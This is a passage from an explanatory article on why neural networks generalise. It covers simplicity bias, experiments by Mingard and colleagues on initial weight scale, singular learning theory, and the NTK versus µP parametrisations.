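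Changing the initial weights also changes where SGD starts, so the weaker preference might not be the cause. To check this, the researchers predicted the complexity of the functions SGD would find by multiplying the probability of each complexity before training by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the probability that a function with error $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random training examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both kinds of network, several targets and different amounts of training data.

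Another experiment excluded every function above a chosen complexity. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further hardly affected the networks with a strong bias toward simple functions, while the random learner's error grew steadily. This is direct evidence that a large capacity does little harm if the learner rarely uses it.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights also led to more complex functions and higher test error. But these networks were too large for the full Bayesian prediction, so the evidence for the same mechanism is weaker. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all. They think feature learning is likely an important reason neural networks do better than other methods on large datasets.

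### What the theories add

To measure the preference for simplicity directly, you have to sample millions of random networks, and when a large network is trained on photographs, no practical number of samples would find the particular function it learns. With SLT you can instead estimate the volume of good settings around one trained network, track that volume during training and compare two solutions to the same task. But you still have to assume that a low λ goes with a simple function, as Skalse objected.

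Tensor programs give the exact distribution of functions for very wide random networks, and they also describe how training changes those networks. For yes/no tasks, random networks in the NTK parametrisation and µP have the same preference for simple functions, because µP only makes the initial output smaller, which doesn't change its sign. But after training, the features are nearly unchanged in the NTK parametrisation, while µP networks have learned new ones. This made a large difference to accuracy in Yang and Hu's test on handwritten characters, and a preference that both kinds of network share before training can't explain it.

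Another, more basic reason not to stop at "networks prefer simple functions" is that the preference itself needs explaining. Simon and colleagues want researchers eventually to derive any such assumption from the architecture, data, task and learning rule. Mingard and colleagues go part of the way by measuring how the preference for simplicity depends on the initial weights.

The role of the data is harder to explain. Every learner does equally badly on average over all possible targets, so a preference for simplicity only helps because real tasks are simple in the right sense. We can use kernel theory to work out how well the kernel's strongest directions have to match a task, but as Mingard and colleagues point out, it doesn't easily explain why they would match.
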